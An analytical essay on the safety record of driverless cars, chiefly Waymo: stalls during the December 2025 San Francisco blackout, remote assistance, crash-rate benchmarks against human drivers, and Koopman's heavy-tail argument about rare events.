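### Blocked streets and the San Francisco power cut

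A driverless car that stops because it cannot determine what to do can block the road. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco officials documented dozens of such stops in the months before August 2023, when the state approved a large expansion of robotaxi service. Soon after, Marcus's *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* described a car stuck in concrete and ten others that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with the people supporting them.

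A much larger stall happened on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That figure may count some cars more than once, since it is about half of Waymo's national fleet at the time. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand.

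At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The cars were programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a car will occasionally send a person a confirmation request before it proceeds. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. In eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Given the 1,500 stalls, that is about one stall for every five signals crossed. The rate is rough because some cars stalled away from intersections, but this is one of the few cases in which the public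 record includes successes as well as failures.

One dark traffic signal is a fairly ordinary nuisance, but hundreds at once, combined with the cellular network failures Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), are clearly a novel situation. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and that this was an "operational management failure". That distinction is useful for engineers, but the harm should count as a machine failure in this comparison either way.

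Crash rates don't include this harm, but it can be measured in dollars, as injuries are. If a 40-minute delay raised a patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, the expected harm would be $142,000 at USDOT's value of a statistical life, slightly more than the value of a "possible injury" in a crash. The one-point increase is an invented figure, and the real one could be far higher for a cardiac arrest and close to zero for a broken wrist. Human drivers also delay ambulances, particularly when traffic signals fail, so only the extra delay counts against driverless cars.

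At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and told city supervisors that it had adjusted its driving software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

Koopman has proposed a full-scale emergency drill, which he compares in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* to the disaster rehearsals that federal rules require airports to hold every three years. A drill can reveal practical mistakes that a simulation would miss, such as a wrong phone number for a hospital. It would be disruptive and expensive, but probably less so than discovering the same mistakes after an earthquake.

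### Borrowing human judgement through remote assistance

Remote assistance gives a driverless car some of the adaptability it would otherwise lack. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their systems worked. Waymo's reply describes the usual sequence, which starts when the car encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. The company's system assigns the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that kind of request. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. The exchange takes seconds, and the software keeps driving in the meantime.

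Agents do not watch the cars continuously or steer them. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla, by contrast, told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, supporting 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet has since grown by about half. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. It concludes that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority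 of situations alone.

Seventy people clearly can't be driving 3,000 cars, but the ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. If each request took an agent 10 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer about 25,000 an hour. The whole fleet covered about 24,000 miles each hour, so the agents could handle about one request per mile. The real number of requests is presumably much lower.

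The companies know how often their staff step in, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven refused to disclose it. Waymo argues that the raw number would be misleading, because its software resolves most requests before an agent answers and some requests are only checks on whether a car is clean. That is a good reason to publish the requests by type. The number of times per million miles that a car needed an agent's answer to proceed would help to estimate f.

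Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if the car recognises that it needs help, the helper understands the scene, there is enough time and control to solve the problem, and the helper is right.

Recognising the need for help is probably the hardest of these, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations unlike its training. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not request help with it. The school bus failures of 2025 show a related problem, in which the software identified the bus but wrongly calculated that it should drive on.

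To understand a scene, a remote agent may need to know what happened before the request for help. Koopman asks whether an agent would know that the car had passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or that a pedestrian on the ground had been hit and had not just tripped. Live video alone might not show either. After the Cruise collision, the vital fact was that a person lay under the car. A driver who got out would have looked there.

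The time remote help takes depends mostly on how long a person needs to understand the scene, which Koopman puts at tens of seconds or more when it is complicated. The connection delay is much shorter. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The longer delay hardly matters when the advice takes seconds and the car avoids collisions by itself, although Markey's office treats it as a serious risk. It would be one if the agents were steering.

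The system depends on agents having time to answer each request, and during the power cut they had too little. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once and 70 agents are on duty, the last car waits almost two and a half minutes when each answer takes 10 seconds. If each answer takes a minute, the last car waits 14 minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next dark traffic signal. Staffing that is sufficient on a normal day can therefore be insufficient when a single event affects the whole city.

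Companies say their cars will reach a safe place if help doesn't come. For example, Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck would pull off the freeway. In its letter, Waymo makes a similar promise about lost connections. The cars that stopped in traffic lanes in San Francisco show that this doesn't always work, at least when an answer is slow to arrive.

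All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, yet in the January 12 school bus case, the car followed a remote agent's mistaken "No" and drove past the bus. The software had requested help because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The office wonders whether the agent had a US driver's license, since Waymo's overseas agents need only a local one. But this agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff, which the office criticizes, probably doesn't explain the mistake.

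Koopman then writes that every driverless car incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. This is true of many incidents but not all. No agent could have helped the car in Santa Monica in the moment before it hit the child, or kept the man in Dallas from being thrown across the road.

### Training on rare scenes

Instead of having the car ask a person for help, developers can train the software to need less help. Koopman's team once found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The natural remedy is to add recordings of people in raincoats and safety vests.

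When recordings are scarce, developers can generate scenes in simulation. Yoshida describes tools from the chip company Nvidia that supply varied training data and let developers test a driving system before it reaches the road. Developers can simulate a thousand floods without endangering anyone, but simulation is limited because people have to decide which scenes to include. Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals worked thousands of times on December 20, but the company had not prepared for the number of requests.

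The recalls allow a crude test of whether such corrections work on the road. Waymo's spring recall report gives dates for 13 freeway intrusions in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. With the new software, there were 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. This small drop doesn't show whether the failure rate fell or rose, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of closures the cars encountered may have changed.

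The school bus fix is also hard to judge. Waymo validated it before installing it, but the cars still passed buses afterwards. Koopman speculates that when retraining fails, the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. This approach can produce sophisticated behavior with less engineering, but developers may struggle to work out which examples would remove an unwanted behavior. Waymo gave a more specific cause for the 2025 failures, a conflict between yielding to a bus and keeping out of its way, but the passes after the fix may have had other causes.

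Measuring whether an update has reduced failures requires many encounters. If a car fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters with a school bus, a test with 200 encounters has an 82 percent chance of showing no failures even before the fix. A developer could run the same test after a useless update, see no failures and conclude that the problem was fixed. Simulation makes it practical to run 100,000 encounters, but the result is only as reliable as the simulated buses are realistic. The most convincing evidence would be the failure rate per real encounter before and after each update, along with results for older situations that the update might have made worse.

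### From incidents to risk

These incidents are good evidence of how driverless cars fail. The popular picture of a machine that can't handle something new describes only part of how they fail.

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The software misread or failed to recognise the situation | Tempe, the Cruise dragging, some closed freeway lanes |
| The software detected the hazard but chose the wrong response | School buses in 2025, the flooded road, some closed freeway lanes |
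| A remote agent gave a wrong answer | The school bus on January 12, 2026 |
| Agents could not answer quickly enough | The San Francisco power cut |

Several of the best-known failures happened in routine situations. School buses are clearly routine, and closed lanes may be routine for cars that regularly use freeways at night. Counting every embarrassing incident as novel would make Nm look too high and Rm too low. An analyst who used those figures would overestimate how well the machine would do in a city with few surprises.

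These incidents can't show the total risk. Teoh and colleagues caution that the crashes that attract the most attention may not represent the broader record. Recalls and headlines cover failures and leave out the cars that stop correctly at a flood, so they can overstate the risk. They can also understate it, because a car that enters a closed lane on an empty road at night may go unnoticed.

Two companies with similar lists of incidents can have very different failure rates. Suppose each reports 10 cars that drove into floodwater in a year. If one fleet encountered 20 flooded roads and the other encountered 20,000, the first failed half the time and the second failed once in 2,000.

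## Comparing the crash records of driverless cars and people

Crash rates account for the uneventful miles that recalls and headlines leave out. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles without a human driver for a meaningful comparison with people, at least for injuries.

### Building a fair benchmark

Driverless-car companies report much smaller bumps than people do. A federal order has required them to report crashes since 2021, and until June 2025 it covered any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues mention a report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Hardly anyone would call the police about that, so comparing all the companies' reports with police records would make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are. One solution is to count only crashes that company reports and police records both capture fairly well, such as those that injure someone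 or set off an airbag.

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. If the police in a city record 68 injury crashes, the real number is probably about 100, so an analyst should divide the police figure by 0.68. Waymo corrects its benchmark for injury crashes this way, but not its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries. Those two may therefore be too low, which would make people look safer than they are.

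The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles.

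Finally, the human miles should come from similar places. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the areas where its taxis operate and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20 percent of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4.8. If the fleet's own rate were 3, it would look slightly worse than people on the first figure and much better on the second.

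Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports these rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
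|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being compared | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. For serious-injury crashes, the figures are about 3 and 58. With only three crashes, the exact percentage reduction is uncertain, but chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap. The record is still too short to compare deaths separately.

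The advantage varies by city. In Los Angeles, Waymo had 0.86 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 2.49, which is 65 percent lower. In San Francisco, where the benchmark was much higher, Waymo's rate was 90 percent lower. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but about 59 percent of the estimated reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's comparison, so the overall result depends heavily on that city's benchmark.

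### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for IIHS, which is funded by insurers and doesn't build cars. To deal with the difference in reporting, they read the companies' accounts of each crash. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed many duplicates, along with events on private property, events with a person driving and events that weren't crashes, which left 736 crashes.

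For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If at least two of the three didn't agree, they discussed the case until they did. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22 percent, and counted both answers as reportable.

The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as the reduction in Waymo's own data.

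The coding is subjective, and the researchers tested it against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes coded "yes", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 16 percent of those coded "no". The last group amounts to about 92 crashes across all companies. If all of them belonged in the count, and Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, its rate would rise to about 2.0 per million miles, still half the human rate.

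The results differed between cities:

| City | Waymo, reportable crashes per million miles | People, reported crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate, so the figure is very weak evidence about Austin. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

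The two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Unreported crashes explain only part of the gap. Dividing the IIHS figures by 0.68 to adjust for them gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49, but only 1.87 for San Francisco.

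The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from geography. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco during the study period, and Waymo weights its benchmark toward the districts where they drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a taxi on a crowded downtown street should not be judged against the crash rate of a quiet suburb, but it makes the result depend on a statistical adjustment. Using 1.87 instead of 6.71 for San Francisco would still leave Waymo with an overall reduction in injury crashes of about 71 percent, down from 82 percent.

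The IIHS study's data end in December 2024, so they cover less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest figures. Nobody has yet applied the study's coding to crashes in the remaining miles.

### Where the advantage lies

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. The middle column below shows how many of each type an average human driver would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
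|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

With driverless cars, injury crashes at intersections and single-vehicle injury crashes have nearly vanished. People cause many of these crashes by running a light, misjudging a gap or drifting off the road. A machine that monitors every direction and obeys the speed limit should avoid most of them.

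Front-to-rear crashes have fallen much less and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues separated the cars that struck from the cars that were hit. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91 percent lower than the human rate, although this figure is based on just two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind, which a stopped car can do little to prevent, was only 40 percent lower.

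A cautious car might also provoke rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly. If this were a serious problem, we would expect Waymo's cars to be hit from behind more often than cars driven by people. The IIHS estimates that they are hit less often, though its margin of error runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often. Abrupt braking may still cause some crashes that a smoother driver would avoid.

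The figures for crashes with cyclists show how misleading a small sample can be. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 62 percent lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's longer record, which has 9 injury crashes where 65 were expected, is much better evidence that its cars are safer around cyclists. The two measures differ slightly, because the federal order required companies to report even very minor contacts with cyclists.

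### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most companies don't publish their mileage, but researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the companies' crash reports into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and the main results come from those that happened in driverless operation.

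The share of driverless-car crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23 to 46 percent of the share for human drivers, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19 to 56 percent. Driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

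This finding fits the results from Waymo and IIHS, but comparing the mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars or people crash more often. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type as people would have the same mix. The language model that sorted the crashes chose the right type about 74 percent of the time where Jang could check it. Its errors would, if anything, have made the shortage of single-vehicle crashes look smaller. Jang could not check the turning crashes directly, so the result for those is less certain.

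An older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), appears to conflict with this. It compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most of the matched scenarios, but they crashed 5.25 times as often as human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as often in turns.

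The study mixed driverless systems with driver assistance, which a person must supervise, so its figures don't describe today's robotaxis. Its "turning" category also covers more than turns across someone's path. The dawn and dusk result is still a useful lead. Half-light is familiar to people because it comes twice a day, but it falls between the day and night recordings, much as Koopman's damp road falls between wet and dry ones. Crash rates per mile for each hour of the day would show whether the weakness persists.

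### Why crash type is only a proxy

These tables group crashes by how the vehicles hit each other, whereas the sorting rule used here depends on what was in the scene beforehand. The tables therefore do not establish that machines have solved routine driving. Intersections and lane keeping are routine for any taxi fleet, but a collision at an intersection could involve an ordinary green light or a signal that has lost power, and a single-vehicle crash could involve a familiar bend or a mattress in the road.

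The 88 front-to-rear crashes are the hardest to classify as routine or novel. Being hit from behind while stopped at a red light is routine, but if a Waymo is hit after stopping in a traffic lane because its software can't interpret a road crew, the crash belongs in the novel cell, even if the damage is the same.

The crash types do support a weaker conclusion, that the machine has probably removed a large part of Rh, the human harm in routine situations. Most of the crashes that have nearly disappeared are kinds that people cause through distraction, drinking and speeding. Going further would require reading the accounts of Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes and sorting the scenes by how often the fleet meets them. That is a small job compared with what the IIHS team did, though companies have blacked out parts of nearly all the accounts.

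### Can we trust the company's data?

Waymo counts its own miles and writes its own crash reports, so people are right to ask for a check. Waymo responds that federal law requires the reports, that NHTSA can act on inconsistencies, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. These safeguards aren't perfect. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2024 federal consent order with Cruise, which had failed to fully report the San Francisco crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

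The wording of reports can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but Jang's language model identified it as such in only 7 when given the company's account. The recorded damage is therefore a more reliable source than the company's account for claims about who hit whom.

Neither problem is likely to explain the main result. Waymo's injury crash rate would equal the human benchmark only if the company had driven 48 million miles instead of 271 million, or had hidden more than four injury crashes for each one it reported. Other drivers, insurers and the police would have their own records of many of those crashes.

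Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers over about 25 million miles. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reduction was 90 percent, so the age of people's cars explains very little of the gap. Because Swiss Re worked with Waymo, this research is a less independent check than the IIHS study.

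### Limited operating conditions

Waymo's crash figures cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark as well makes the comparison fairer, but these crash rates don't cover freeway driving, where Waymo's cars have driven into construction zones.

The match on surface streets is imperfect too. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, where people had about a fifth of theirs. Nobody has published the mileage on each kind of road, so we can't tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from using slower streets. Slow streets tend to have less severe crashes but often have more junctions and pedestrians.

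The human benchmark includes some storms in which Waymo's cars don't drive, but this makes little difference in these cities because only 4.9 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes while keeping the human miles unchanged would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68 to 67 percent.

About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for people. We can't tell from the available data whether this is because its taxis do more of their driving at night, when everyone's risk is higher, or because they are worse at driving in the dark. If they do drive more at night, a fairer benchmark would account for that added risk.

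These limits don't undermine the comparison as long as the conclusion stays within them, but 0.67 can't be used as a forecast for Minneapolis in January.

### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has no occupants who could be injured. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, and 81 percent of those were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55 percent of the occupied cars.

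Jang estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human-driven cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, although occupied taxis may also drive on different routes and at different times than empty ones.

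We can use these figures for a rough correction. If every Waymo had carried passengers and injuries had become proportionally more common, its rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 1.04 injury crashes per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark. Waymo's airbag rate was also 82 percent lower than the human one, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

Correcting for empty cars makes sense when measuring how well the machine drives, but not when counting how many people get hurt, because an empty car exposes fewer people to injury. An injury count does have to include the extra miles that robotaxis drive empty. At Waymo's reported rates, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before it caused as many injury crashes, and empty trips alone are unlikely to add that many miles.

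### One company's results

Nearly all the evidence on crash rates concerns Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can tell how often their cars crash.

The record of Cruise, which ended its driverless service in 2023, suggests that companies can differ. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of its reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. They thought the driverless car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's 41 crashes at that level and 16 percent of Waymo's 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

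Early comparisons of the companies' rates were based on very little driving. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used data from about one million driverless miles by Waymo in San Francisco and 750,000 by Cruise.

One of Jang's findings seems to extend beyond Waymo. With Waymo left out, automated cars struck the car ahead about 14 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, though the margin of error runs from 0 to 45. Most of these systems may be good at not hitting the car in front. The rest of Waymo's record shows only that one machine has had a low crash rate in certain cities, so a regulator judging a new company would need that company's own mileage and crash data.

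### An average that includes drunk drivers

Koopman's point that average death rates include drunk drivers and speeders also applies to Waymo's benchmark. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says being safer than humans is better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace the driving people actually do. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with average drivers and with good drivers equally legitimate, but note that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

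We can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. To match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, these drivers would need to crash 82 percent less often than average. If sobriety and attention halved the average rate to 1.9, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower.

Waymo has also tried to answer the objection by simulating a good driver. Its model, NIEON, represents a person who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, a standard no real driver meets all the time.

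NIEON's response time comes from Waymo's model of human reactions, described earlier. In that model, evidence of danger builds up, for example as an oncoming car starts to turn left instead of waiting, and the driver acts once there is enough. Waymo fitted the timing to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road, so the model reacts sooner when a danger becomes obvious quickly. NIEON then brakes hard, with or without swerving. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark for its software and explains that it can make the test stricter by changing the model's response time.

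### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the model and Waymo's software on real fatal crashes. They work for Waymo and first released the study in 2022, so it describes older software.

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 crashes for which it had enough material. The researchers then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as heavy trucks, and roads where Waymo's cars did not operate, which left 91 driver positions in 72 crashes. They simulated these crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

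In 52 of these positions, the original driver had made the initial mistake, such as running a light. The software avoided all 52 crashes by not repeating it. In the other 39, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of those crashes without an emergency maneuver, often by slowing down early. In three others, it was hit from behind and could do nothing.

That left 16 emergencies in which hard braking or steering might help. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON. All six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to react before impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

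The result weakens the objection about drunk drivers, because an attentive person would not obviously have done better than the machine. But a difference of two crashes in 16 is small. The comparison also covers only the last moments, after each emergency began. Scanlon and colleagues started NIEON at the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so NIEON benefited from the software's earlier caution. A real attentive driver might have approached more slowly or too fast.

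A more serious limitation is that crash records in general contain hardly any of the situations that people handle reliably, as Koopman, Kane and Black pointed out. Replaying human crashes can show that a machine avoids people's mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the machine would make.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), meant to represent a careful and competent person. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo. A more realistic model would make the comparison with good drivers more convincing, but it would have the same blind spot if engineers tested it only on human crashes.

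### What the totals imply about novel events

The road record includes whatever the cars met, so it doesn't have this blind spot. Waymo's total of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is the sum of its routine crashes and its crashes in novel situations, or Rm + f × Nm. The routine part can't be negative, so the novel part was at most 0.67.

This limits how often novel events can have happened and how badly the cars can have handled them. If Waymo's cars had a 10 percent chance of an injury crash in each novel event, like the machine in the earlier worked example, they could have met at most 6.7 such events per million miles. If they met 33 per million miles, the break-even frequency in that example, their chance of an injury crash in each one was at most 2 percent. So either novel events are rare on these streets or the cars usually get through them without hurting anyone, but we can't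 tell which from the total.

Waymo similarly argues that its cars regularly encounter challenging situations, such as pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't handle them. That is a fair inference, but situations that a fleet encounters regularly may be routine by the sorting rule used here. The argument is stronger for events that are rare but not extremely rare. An event that happens once in a million miles has probably happened to the fleet about 270 times, so the total already includes any injuries it causes, but an event that happens once in a billion miles has probably not happened yet.

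The record also combines many versions of the software. More than four fifths of the miles were driven in 2025 or later, so the average mostly reflects recent driving. But a new version with a new fault, like the one that made cars pass stopped school buses, could raise the injury rate for months before the overall average changed much.

In the cities where it now operates, Waymo has 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. People would be the safer drivers only if novel events added more than four times as many injury crashes as Waymo's cars now have from all causes.

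## Estimating harm from rare events not yet seen

Severe enough events that Waymo's cars have not yet met could cancel their safety advantage over human drivers. About 11 people die on American roads for every billion miles driven. If a driverless fleet had a fault that appeared on average once in a billion miles and killed 11 people each time, perhaps by sending a car into a crowd, that fault alone would cause as many deaths per mile as human driving. A fleet that had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have a 76 percent chance of never having met the fault, in which case its record would look excellent.

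There may also be a great many such faults. Engineers use the term "heavy tail" when each kind of rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they pose a substantial risk.

### Koopman's 100 and 100,000 surprises

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed how a heavy tail affects testing. He imagined a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. The test result depends on how many kinds of surprise make up that rate.

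| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between events of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear in the test | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind that appeared | Far more than a million, with luck | 1.01 million |

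If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developer sees them all in the test and can fix them. With 100,000 kinds, the developer sees only about 1 percent. Fixing those removes 1 percent of the risk, so the car goes from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. Halving the rate this way would take about 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years at four million miles a week.

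Real roads probably have both common and rare kinds of surprise. Suppose 50 of the more common kinds account for half the risk and 50,000 rarer kinds account for the other half. A billion miles of testing and fixing would improve the car to one surprise per 2.0 million miles. Another nine billion would improve it only to one per 2.2 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, warns that for this reason a developer who relies only on road testing and fixing each failure might never reach acceptable safety.

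Koopman's figures are an illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. The example assumes that each fix eliminates only one kind of surprise, but training a car on one flooded road might help it handle other standing water. If each of the 1,000 or so fixes eliminated 100 kinds at random, they would remove about 63 percent of the risk. How far fixes generalize therefore matters as much as how many kinds of surprise there are, and nobody has published a good measurement of it.

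The blog post suggests another way around the problem, building cars that can recognise unfamiliar situations. If a car recognised half of all surprises and stopped safely, its rate of harm from them would halve, whether there were 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. But machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

A heavy tail does not make the total rate of surprises harder to measure. Both of Koopman's tests produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, which is plenty for estimating how often surprises happen in the same places with the same software. The number of different kinds of surprise determines how much the developer can improve the car by fixing those already seen.

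### What one-off events reveal

A developer can tell which of Koopman's two cases it is in by counting the kinds of event that have happened exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of events observed roughly estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

If there were 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the test would be one-offs, meaning their kind appeared only once, so the next surprise would have a 99 percent chance of being a new kind. If there were only 100 kinds, the test would almost certainly have no one-offs, and the chance that the next surprise was new would be close to zero. Dividing the number of one-offs by the miles driven gives the rate at which new kinds appear, which is 990 per billion miles in the first case.

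Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo in 48 of them, hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12, and hit a moving one in 12.

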